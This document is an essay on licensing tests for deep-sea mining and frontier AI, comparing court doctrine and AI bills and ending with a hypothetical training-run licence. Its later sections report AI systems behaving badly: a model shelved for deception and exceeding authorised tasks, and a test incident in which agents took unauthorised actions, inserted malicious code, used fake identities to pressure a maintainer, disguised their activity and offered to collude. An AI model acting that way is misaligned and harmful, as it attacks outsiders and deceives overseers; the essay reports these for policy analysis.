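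Both sides have since won some of the wording they wanted. A draft of March 2023 inserted "unlawful" into the definition, and the ecological criteria from the fishing guidelines now appear in one of the two bracketed definitions. A clear definition is possible. Western Australia's guidance on dredging defines "serious damage" as damage to seabed life that is effectively irreversible or unlikely to recover for at least five years. Biologists could already apply that test to a nodule field, and they would find serious damage wherever the collector had passed. This may be why the Authority's members find it hard to agree on a definition that clear.

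### What vagueness buys and what it costs

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) weigh the same choice for frontier AI. They find that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. High-level principles adapt better and suit a regulator who doesn't yet know what companies should do, but they cost more to enforce.

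Precise rules are also easier to evade. If the law banned plumes of more than 500 square kilometres, a company could split one mine into two applications, or design a collector that dropped the same sediment in a thicker layer over a smaller area. An official applying a "precautionary" standard could reject both. But the official could also refuse one company and approve another with an almost identical plan, and companies would have more reason to lobby the official.

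Companies can also exploit an undefined standard because they know their own costs and the regulator usually doesn't. A nodule-mining company might claim that a less damaging collector would bankrupt it. If the test depends on what is reasonable, the regulator has to check the claim or believe it. The company gains much less from exaggerating its costs when a fixed limit is already in force.

Schuett and colleagues recommend regulating frontier AI through principles at first and adding rules over time, while overseeing companies closely and urgently building up regulators' capacity. They assume that companies are best placed to develop safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise. If so, close oversight is essential, because a vague principle enforced by a weak regulator would largely mean whatever the companies took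 it to mean. The Authority's Commission already has this problem, since it has usually met for about four weeks a year.

### Benzene and the finding of significant risk

American courts have dealt with two separate complaints about vague laws. One is that an agency acted without making the finding its statute requires, and the other is that Congress unlawfully handed over its power to make law.

The leading case on findings began in 1978, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. High exposure to benzene causes leukaemia, but there was little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. OSHA presumed that no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The new limit would have lowered exposure for about 35,000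 workers, at a capital cost that OSHA estimated at about $266 million.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. According to Justice Stevens's opinion in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), a "safe" workplace need not be risk-free, so OSHA had to find that the existing limit left workers at *significant* risk before tightening it. Four of the nine justices supported this reading. A fifth agreed with the result because he thought Congress had given away too much legislative power in the law.

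Stevens denied that the requirement was "a mathematical straitjacket". A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant. A reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA could decide where to draw the line between these risks. It could also use assumptions that erred towards too much protection, as long as reputable scientists supported them.

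OSHA might have won on these benchmarks. Industry witnesses had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is 1 death per 90,000 workers a year, or a risk of about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half of Stevens's one in a thousand. But OSHA rejected the estimate without making a finding of its own. In 1987 it adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with a quantitative estimate of the risk.

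Stevens also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Congress can still place the burden on a company, and Stevens noted that it had done so in some laws on toxic substances. A licensing statute should therefore assign the burden expressly, because a regulator who reads a vague word such as "safe" as shifting the burden to the company may lose in court.

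### How open a choice Congress may hand over

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it lets the agency make binding decisions. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to set air pollution limits that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the agency tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. Scientists knew of no level above zero at which either pollutant was harmless, so any limit short of a total ban would leave some harm.

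In 1999 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency's reading of the Act contained no intelligible principle, because it gave no way to determine how much harm was too much. The court sent the limits back so the agency could adopt a narrower reading.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia took "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and wrote that the Court had never demanded a "determinate criterion" for how much harm is too much. The Court had struck down only two statutes for lack of an intelligible principle, both in 1935, and had upheld laws directing agencies to act in the "public interest". Scalia added that an agency can't rescue an invalid statute by choosing a narrow interpretation, because making that choice would itself be exercising legislative power.

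If every level of ozone does some harm, nobody can determine what is "necessary" to protect health under Scalia's definition without first deciding how much illness to accept. The Supreme Court left that decision to the agency, much as the Atomic Energy Act leaves "adequate protection" to nuclear regulators. The Court did hold that the agency may not consider the cost of compliance, which limits the reasons the agency can give for a standard but does not determine how strict the standard must be.

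Opponents of broad delegation tried again by challenging the fees that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for poor and rural customers. Congress had set no maximum and required only that the funding be "sufficient". In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, because the Federal Communications Commission may not raise more than the programme needs. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court also accepted a private company's role in running the scheme, because the company only advises the government, which makes the decisions.

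Unlike "requisite" and "sufficient", "precautionary" pushes the regulator towards more protection without indicating when to stop. American courts would probably still uphold it, given what they have accepted under "public interest", especially if the rest of the statute described the harm and listed the factors to weigh. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that the main opinions in the 2025 case all emphasised this wider context and the need for Congress to give more guidance when it grants more power. A test for a few seabed mines may therefore need less detail than one for a technology used across the economy.

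### Who decides what the words mean

Even a valid test leaves open whether the agency or the court interprets it. For 40 years American judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024, and courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains.

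Congress can still give an agency discretion over an undefined licensing test. CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) notes that the majority recognised such grants as lawful and common. When Congress does this, a court decides where the agency's discretion ends and whether the agency has used it reasonably.

The wording of a test therefore matters more than it used to. If a statute requires a plan to be "precautionary", a judge might treat the word's meaning as a question of law and decide it. If the statute says "precautionary in the judgment of the regulator", the judge has more reason to defer to the regulator. The first version could produce a stable definition, but it might come from a judge who knows little about sediment. The second leaves the decision to experts and makes it easier for a new government to change the interpretation.

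### Proportionality in European courts

European Union courts focus more on whether the authority's measure is proportionate than on whether the legislature delegated too much power. A proportionate measure is suitable for its purpose, is no more restrictive than necessary, and does not impose burdens out of proportion to its aims. When the science is complex, judges apply this test lightly and usually intervene only if the authority made an obvious error. They are stricter about procedure and, as in *Pfizer*, require a scientific assessment and adequate reasons, especially if the authority departs from its experts' advice.

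In 2013 the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides and another insecticide, fipronil, because of the danger to bees. In May 2018 the EU's General Court upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions, and the Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal in 2021. But in a separate judgment that same May, the General Court annulled most of the fipronil restrictions because the Commission had not assessed the likely consequences of acting and of doing nothing. The court did not find that fipronil was safe for bees.

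An agency could therefore lose in court in Europe for ignoring costs, and in the United States, under the Clean Air Act, for considering them. Whether an American agency may consider costs depends on the statute, while the European requirement to consider them comes from general principles that apply even if the legislation doesn't mention costs. A European regulator that refused to license a full-scale mine would probably have to explain why a smaller mine or stricter monitoring would not be enough.

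The Authority faces weaker review than either. Article 189 of the Law of the Sea Convention bars the Seabed Disputes Chamber from substituting its own discretion for the Authority's and from striking down the Authority's regulations. The Chamber can hear claims that a particular decision breached the Convention or a contract, exceeded the Authority's powers or misused them. A state that thought the Commission had applied "effective protection" too leniently would have trouble framing its complaint as one of these claims. Clear regulations therefore matter more for seabed mining than for air pollution, where judges can examine the agency's reasoning closely.

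### The record a regulator needs

American and European courts let legislatures use words of degree such as "significant", "requisite" or "adequate" without setting a number, and they let regulators choose a number that science doesn't dictate. Courts object when a regulator skips a finding that the law requires or assumes that a vague word has shifted the burden of proof.

An official who refuses the nodule mine under a law that allows approval "only if the plan is precautionary" should identify the harm, such as lasting damage to the protected zone next door. The decision should set out the evidence for that harm and explain why its size and likelihood are unacceptable. If the plume forecast relies on pessimistic assumptions, the official should name them and cite scientists who consider them reasonable. A European court would also expect the decision to describe the consequences of refusal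 and of the milder options.

An approval needs an equally careful record. After the New Zealand iron-sand judgment, an official who approves the nodule mine should have enough baseline data to judge whether each condition would work. The official should also explain any departure from the threshold applied to earlier applicants.

Two officials could meet these requirements and still reach opposite decisions on the same mine, one accepting a 5 per cent chance of lasting damage and the other refusing it. If the statute let the regulator decide how much risk was acceptable and both officials explained their choice, a court would probably uphold either decision.

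## The tests that laws and proposals now set for frontier AI

No American or European law requires an official to approve a frontier training run before it starts. The laws in force mostly make developers publish safety plans and report accidents, and the stricter proposals mostly apply to a model's release. But many of these laws and proposals include a test that depends on a loosely defined word, such as "unreasonable", "acceptable" or "imminent". Their drafters usually set a numerical threshold for the harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but didn't specify how likely that harm has to be.

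### California's "unreasonable risk"

California's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It did not define "unreasonable", so a developer whose model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping terrorists kill thousands of people would have had to guess whether it could release the model.

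The developer would have judged the risk first, without anyone's approval, and the state attorney general could have sued if the developer got it wrong. The ban also would not have applied to training or evaluation. Before training a model, the developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol, but would not have had to show that the training run would be safe.

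Legislators also changed how careful a developer had to be. An earlier version required "reasonable assurance" of safety, defined as not requiring full or practical certainty. Opponents still attacked it as a demand to prove that every possible use was harmless. Brookings, a Washington think tank, suspects that this misreading helped get the phrase removed. The final bill required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Courts often judge care by what others in the same business do, so a developer might have met that standard by being about as careful as its competitors, even if none of them could rule out a catastrophe.

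Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), the incident can involve a model evading its developer's control, but the definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere. A California State Assembly analysis adds that a fall in share prices does not count as damage.

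Large developers must publish their safety policies and risk analyses and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines what a developer must write about, not what it may release. A company that published and followed a plan accepting a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would apparently not violate this part of the law.

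### New York's two versions

New York made the same change within a single law. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced in March 2025, and the version legislators passed that June prohibited releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the threshold for critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Again, the definition did not specify when a risk of that harm became unreasonable.

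The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* complained that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what the phrase meant. That is partly right, since the attorney general would have chosen which developers to sue. But the attorney general would then have had to persuade a judge, who would have made the final decision about its meaning.

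Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendment dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and copied much of California's approach. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, large developers will then have to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of frontier models, normally every three months. This is a useful addition because a developer may use a powerful model in its own research for months before the public sees it.

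The amended Act's list of reportable incidents has a gap because, under the New York State Senate text, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. An incident like that injures nobody, so a developer would have to report it under another item on the list, such as the one on models that deceive their developers.

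In both states, then, a duty to describe risk became law and a duty to keep it below an undefined level did not.

### European companies' own criteria

The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then assess and mitigate risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not specify how much risk may remain afterwards.

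The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, lets each signatory write its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk. The signatory normally defines these as tiers of measurable capability and allows a safety margin. It then promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

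As written, this is the strictest commitment now in force, because it covers development as well as release. But a company sets its own criteria and can pass by choosing lenient ones. Applicants under the new American licensing route for nuclear reactors also propose their own risk targets, but the regulator has to accept them before construction begins. An AI provider sends its criteria and risk reports to the Commission but can release the model without waiting for an answer.

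The Commission can now object afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, August 2026). If the Commission rejected a company's criteria as too lenient, it would have to give reasons, and other companies could learn from them what "acceptable" means. Its power over training is less certain, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has no say over a model it never sells.

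### OpenAI's test for GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI applied its own test in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

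The decision is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a release, even when competitors are releasing models every few weeks. However, OpenAI applied the test only after training the model, and it was free to change the standard. California's law would at most have required it to publish the change and a justification. OpenAI (November 2026) writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

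### Early access and the June export controls

The US government gained considerable influence over model releases in 2026 without a new statute. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and draft a voluntary framework for reviewing such models.

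Under the framework, a developer gives the government up to 30 days of access before other trusted partners receive the model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to an article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, that clause was left over from a dispute about whether voluntary review would become a licensing system.

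The classified threshold only determines which models the government wants to see. Exceeding it doesn't mean a model has passed or failed, and nothing public indicates what the government would consider too dangerous to release. A fairly favourable assessment on the legal website Just Security called the benchmark a sturdy foundation for review but regretted that the order did not make review binding. The assessment may be right, since a regulator that can measure hacking ability is better placed than one that can't. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold has to guess, much as it would under a vague standard, even if officials have a precise number.

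On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed, and reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

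Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders said the same in an open letter. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic and the government negotiated their agreement in private, so the next developer cannot tell which of its terms the government would insist on.

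OpenAI's next model was also affected. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner's account of these events for the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, that the framework was still unpublished, which left it unclear which models it covers and even who may read it.

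Conner's description fits GPT-5.6 fairly well. The company held back a finished model and released it widely once officials agreed, roughly as it would under a licence. The description fits the Anthropic case less well, because Commerce acted after the release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. There are also only two cases, and a developer could still legally release a model without asking, though after June few would want to risk the government's response.

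This system gives developers few of the safeguards that make an undefined licensing test tolerable. A nodule company that fails a "precautionary" test under American or European law can expect written reasons and, usually, court review. Anthropic received an order with no published criteria, under export laws that exempt most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. Officials may have had good reasons for the order, but outsiders cannot check them.

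In September the companies made further promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The one-page accord refers to monitoring models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as after release. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or which standards they would apply. An auditor could confirm that a company has controls and still have no basis for deciding whether its model is safe enough.

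### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in a short framework in September 2023. An independent body would have run it, and developers would have needed risk management and testing programmes to get a licence. The framework didn't state how safe a model had to be.

Their later bill, US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is more detailed. It would make developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. It would ban them from releasing such a model without taking part, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. But the bill is weaker in one respect, because it has no pass mark. A developer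 that cooperated fully could release its model even if the resulting report found that the model was likely to escape human control.

The bill's definitions would not work as a pass mark either. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this covers a chatbot writing four paragraphs when asked for three. "Adverse AI incidents" also include a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets", which no test of a single model could measure. These definitions do little harm while officials only collect data, but almost every model would fail if Congress later used them to decide what developers may release.

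Congress may have to face that problem, because the Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. Collecting evidence before choosing a standard is sensible and resembles the case for test mining. The senators wrote in a September 2026 letter pressing for a vote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley has also proposed making companies liable for agents they design recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". A liability rule of this kind requires no approval in advance.

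### The FRONTIER Act's two tests

The most detailed test is in the proposed US *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

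Unusually, the bill defines this phrase. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This fills the gap that SB 1047 left, but the test may be very lenient. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. (The figures are invented.) That is an average of 100 deaths. At $13 million a life, close to the value that US transport officials use, the expected loss is:

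0.01 × 10,000 × $13 million = $1.3 billion

The benefits are nearly 40 times as large, so the model passes. It would still pass on these figures until the chance of the attack reached about 38 per cent. The bill does not prescribe a formula, so a verifier could reject the model sooner by giving extra weight to catastrophe. But the bill has no equivalent of the two limits discussed earlier, the ban on considering cost in "adequate protection" and the New Zealand majority's bottom line on material harm. It also does not specify whose benefits count, or who anticipates them.

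Much would depend on the verifiers, who would propose their own benchmarks when applying for a licence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes continuing assessment of the company, which would not need approval before training or release. A verifier who found an *imminent* catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", which could include stopping a training run. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. At a hearing the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. A court could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day,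 and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which describes when the risk exists rather than when the catastrophe would happen. If a model has a material chance of helping somebody build a weapon two years from now, that risk is arguably present today. The developer's lawyers would answer that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add a further limit. A judge would have to decide whether the Secretary can stop only models that are about to cause a disaster or almost any model that poses a serious long-term danger.

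The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the June export controls, although officials could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason for a restriction. The bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those of California and New York. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in committee.

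Several other proposals would give the government power to intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Senate negotiators have drafted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, have introduced a separate risk management bill (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). By early December, Congress had enacted none of these proposals.

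### Anthropic's draft and the superintelligence statement

In October 2026 Politico revealed a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA, the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

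Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could stop a model first and defend the order afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay in use until the government had persuaded a judge. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. The same post quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thinks the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act but pretty reasonable. He notes that the emergency powers are the ones that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. The worry had some basis, because the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that summer. But getting a judge's approval takes time, so the requirement would be least useful in a real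 emergency.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, puts the burden of proof on those who want to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

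Suppose a company plans to train a superintelligent model, and a third of the leading researchers believe it has a 5 per cent chance of escaping control and killing millions within a few years. The rest think it is safe. The government would probably fail to show that the risk was imminent, so the company could go ahead under Anthropic's draft. It could not start under the statement, because a third of the field is surely enough to prevent a broad consensus. Neither result requires settling which researchers are right, and the draft would allow the model while the statement would forbid it in nearly every case where the evidence is uncertain.

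The statement leaves even more undefined than the draft. It does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, which fields they should come from, how to measure public support, or who would lift the ban. That is understandable in a public appeal of a sentence or two, but a legislature would have to answer all of these questions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar avoided them by announcing a bill with a permanent ban. According to the summary quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the ban covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Computers already exceed people at some cognitive tasks, so the ban's reach would depend on how many tasks count.

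### The tests compared

Only the European code, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and the proposed bans on superintelligence clearly cover development itself. None of them requires an official to approve or refuse applications to train a model.

| Test | Who decides | What it controls | Harm words | Burden of proof | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer, then a court | Release and most uses, but not training | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | State, in court | Critical harm, but not "unreasonable" |
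| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer | Disclosure only | "Catastrophic risk" | Nobody has to prove safety | Deaths, damage and causes |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | Developer, then a court | Release | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | State, in court | Critical harm, but not "unreasonable" |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) | Developer | Disclosure only | "Catastrophic risk" | Nobody has to prove safety | Similar to California's |
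| EU AI Act and code of practice | Provider, supervised by the Commission | Development, release and use, for companies that sign the code | "Acceptable" systemic risk | Provider must justify its assessment | Provider chooses what is acceptable |
| US executive order and export controls | Federal officials | Release, in practice | Unpublished | Unpublished | None public |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nobody; the Energy Department only tests | Release by developers who do not take part | "Adverse AI incident" | Developer must cooperate, not prove safety | Many terms, but no pass mark |
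| FRONTIER Act, verification | Licensed private verifier | No advance approval | "Acceptable levels" of mitigation | Not clearly assigned | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Commerce Secretary | Development, release and internal use | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary | "Present or impending" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge | Release or use | Foreseeable, imminent risk | Government | Size and source of the harm |
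| Superintelligence statement | Nobody named | Development of superintelligence | "Safely and controllably" | In effect, those who want to build it | Superintelligence, but not "consensus" |
| OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Release | Company alignment standards | Set by the company | Set by the company |

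## Putting a training run through a precautionary test

Suppose a developer applies to train a model with 10<sup>28</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times as many as its last one. The run would take five months and cost $5 billion. The legislature has copied its licensing test from the seabed draft, so the regulator may approve the run only if the plan gives "full effect" to the precautionary approach, ensures effective protection of the public from harmful effects, and causes no effects outside the approved data centre during training. (The developer, the figures and the law are all imaginary.)

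The application contains a forecast of the model's capabilities, test results from earlier models, a security plan and a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the run is acceptably safe. Much of the information the official would most want won't exist until training is under way.

| Question | Evidence before training | Evidence only during or after training |
|---|---|---|
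| How capable will the model be? | Forecasts based on smaller models | Capability tests of the model itself |
| How will it behave? | Tests of earlier models | Tests, monitoring and incidents involving this model |
| Could someone steal it? | Security plan, inspections, trial break-ins | Real attempts at theft |
| How much harm would it do? | Risk models built on experts' estimates | Records of misuse and near misses |

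### What the licence would cover

A nodule collector does its damage while it operates, whereas any harm from a training run may come months later, when somebody uses the model. The run itself mostly produces the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. An official could reasonably ask why the run needs a licence if another official will check the model before release.

An AI model can cause harm before it is released, partly because it can be stolen. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a failed drug sitting on a shelf endangers few people, whereas little except good security and intellectual property law stops others from misusing an unreleased model. The developer can also use the model internally. And because developers now often train models by having them attempt tasks with software tools, a badly isolated model could affect outside computers before training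 ends. A licence for the run would therefore have to cover storage of the weights, internal use and isolation of the training computers.

The licence must also specify what the regulator has approved. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but Carpenter and Ezell note that further training, or software that connects a model to new tools, can change the model's risks. Suppose our developer uses another 2 per cent of its computing power to teach the approved model to find software flaws. Unless the licence lists the training methods, tools and internal uses that the regulator considered, nobody can tell whether this extra training needs a new application.

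The legislature would probably use computing power to decide which runs need a licence. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends this because governments often learn what a model can do only after training, while the developer plans how much computing power to use in advance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept computing power as a first filter but not as a pass mark, because it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. This is awkward for the official, because computing power is also the only quantity in the application that anyone can state precisely before the run.

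### The trigger and the 2026 incident

For the Seabed Disputes Chamber, "plausible indications of potential risks" are enough to trigger precaution. A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, produced such indications. UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

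In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. After someone confronted it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

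AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the result doesn't show how often a released model would behave this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that nobody could solve the challenge within its intended limits, although agents misbehaved in other runs without this fault. But a trigger requires evidence of danger, not a measured rate, so a developer that wants to train a model more capable than Mythos 5 could hardly dismiss the risk as conjecture.

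The trigger would therefore apply to nearly every frontier training run, so it would not help the official tell a good application from a bad one. The decision would depend on the harm threshold and the burden of proof.

### What tests of earlier models can predict

The application's best evidence about behaviour comes from the developer's earlier models. AISI's later investigation shows how uncertain that evidence is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment before the attack. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The investigators edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

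After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 edits. After the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would cause real harm. A regulator who relied on a model's answers to safety questions would have learned little about what it would do.

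The investigators also ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

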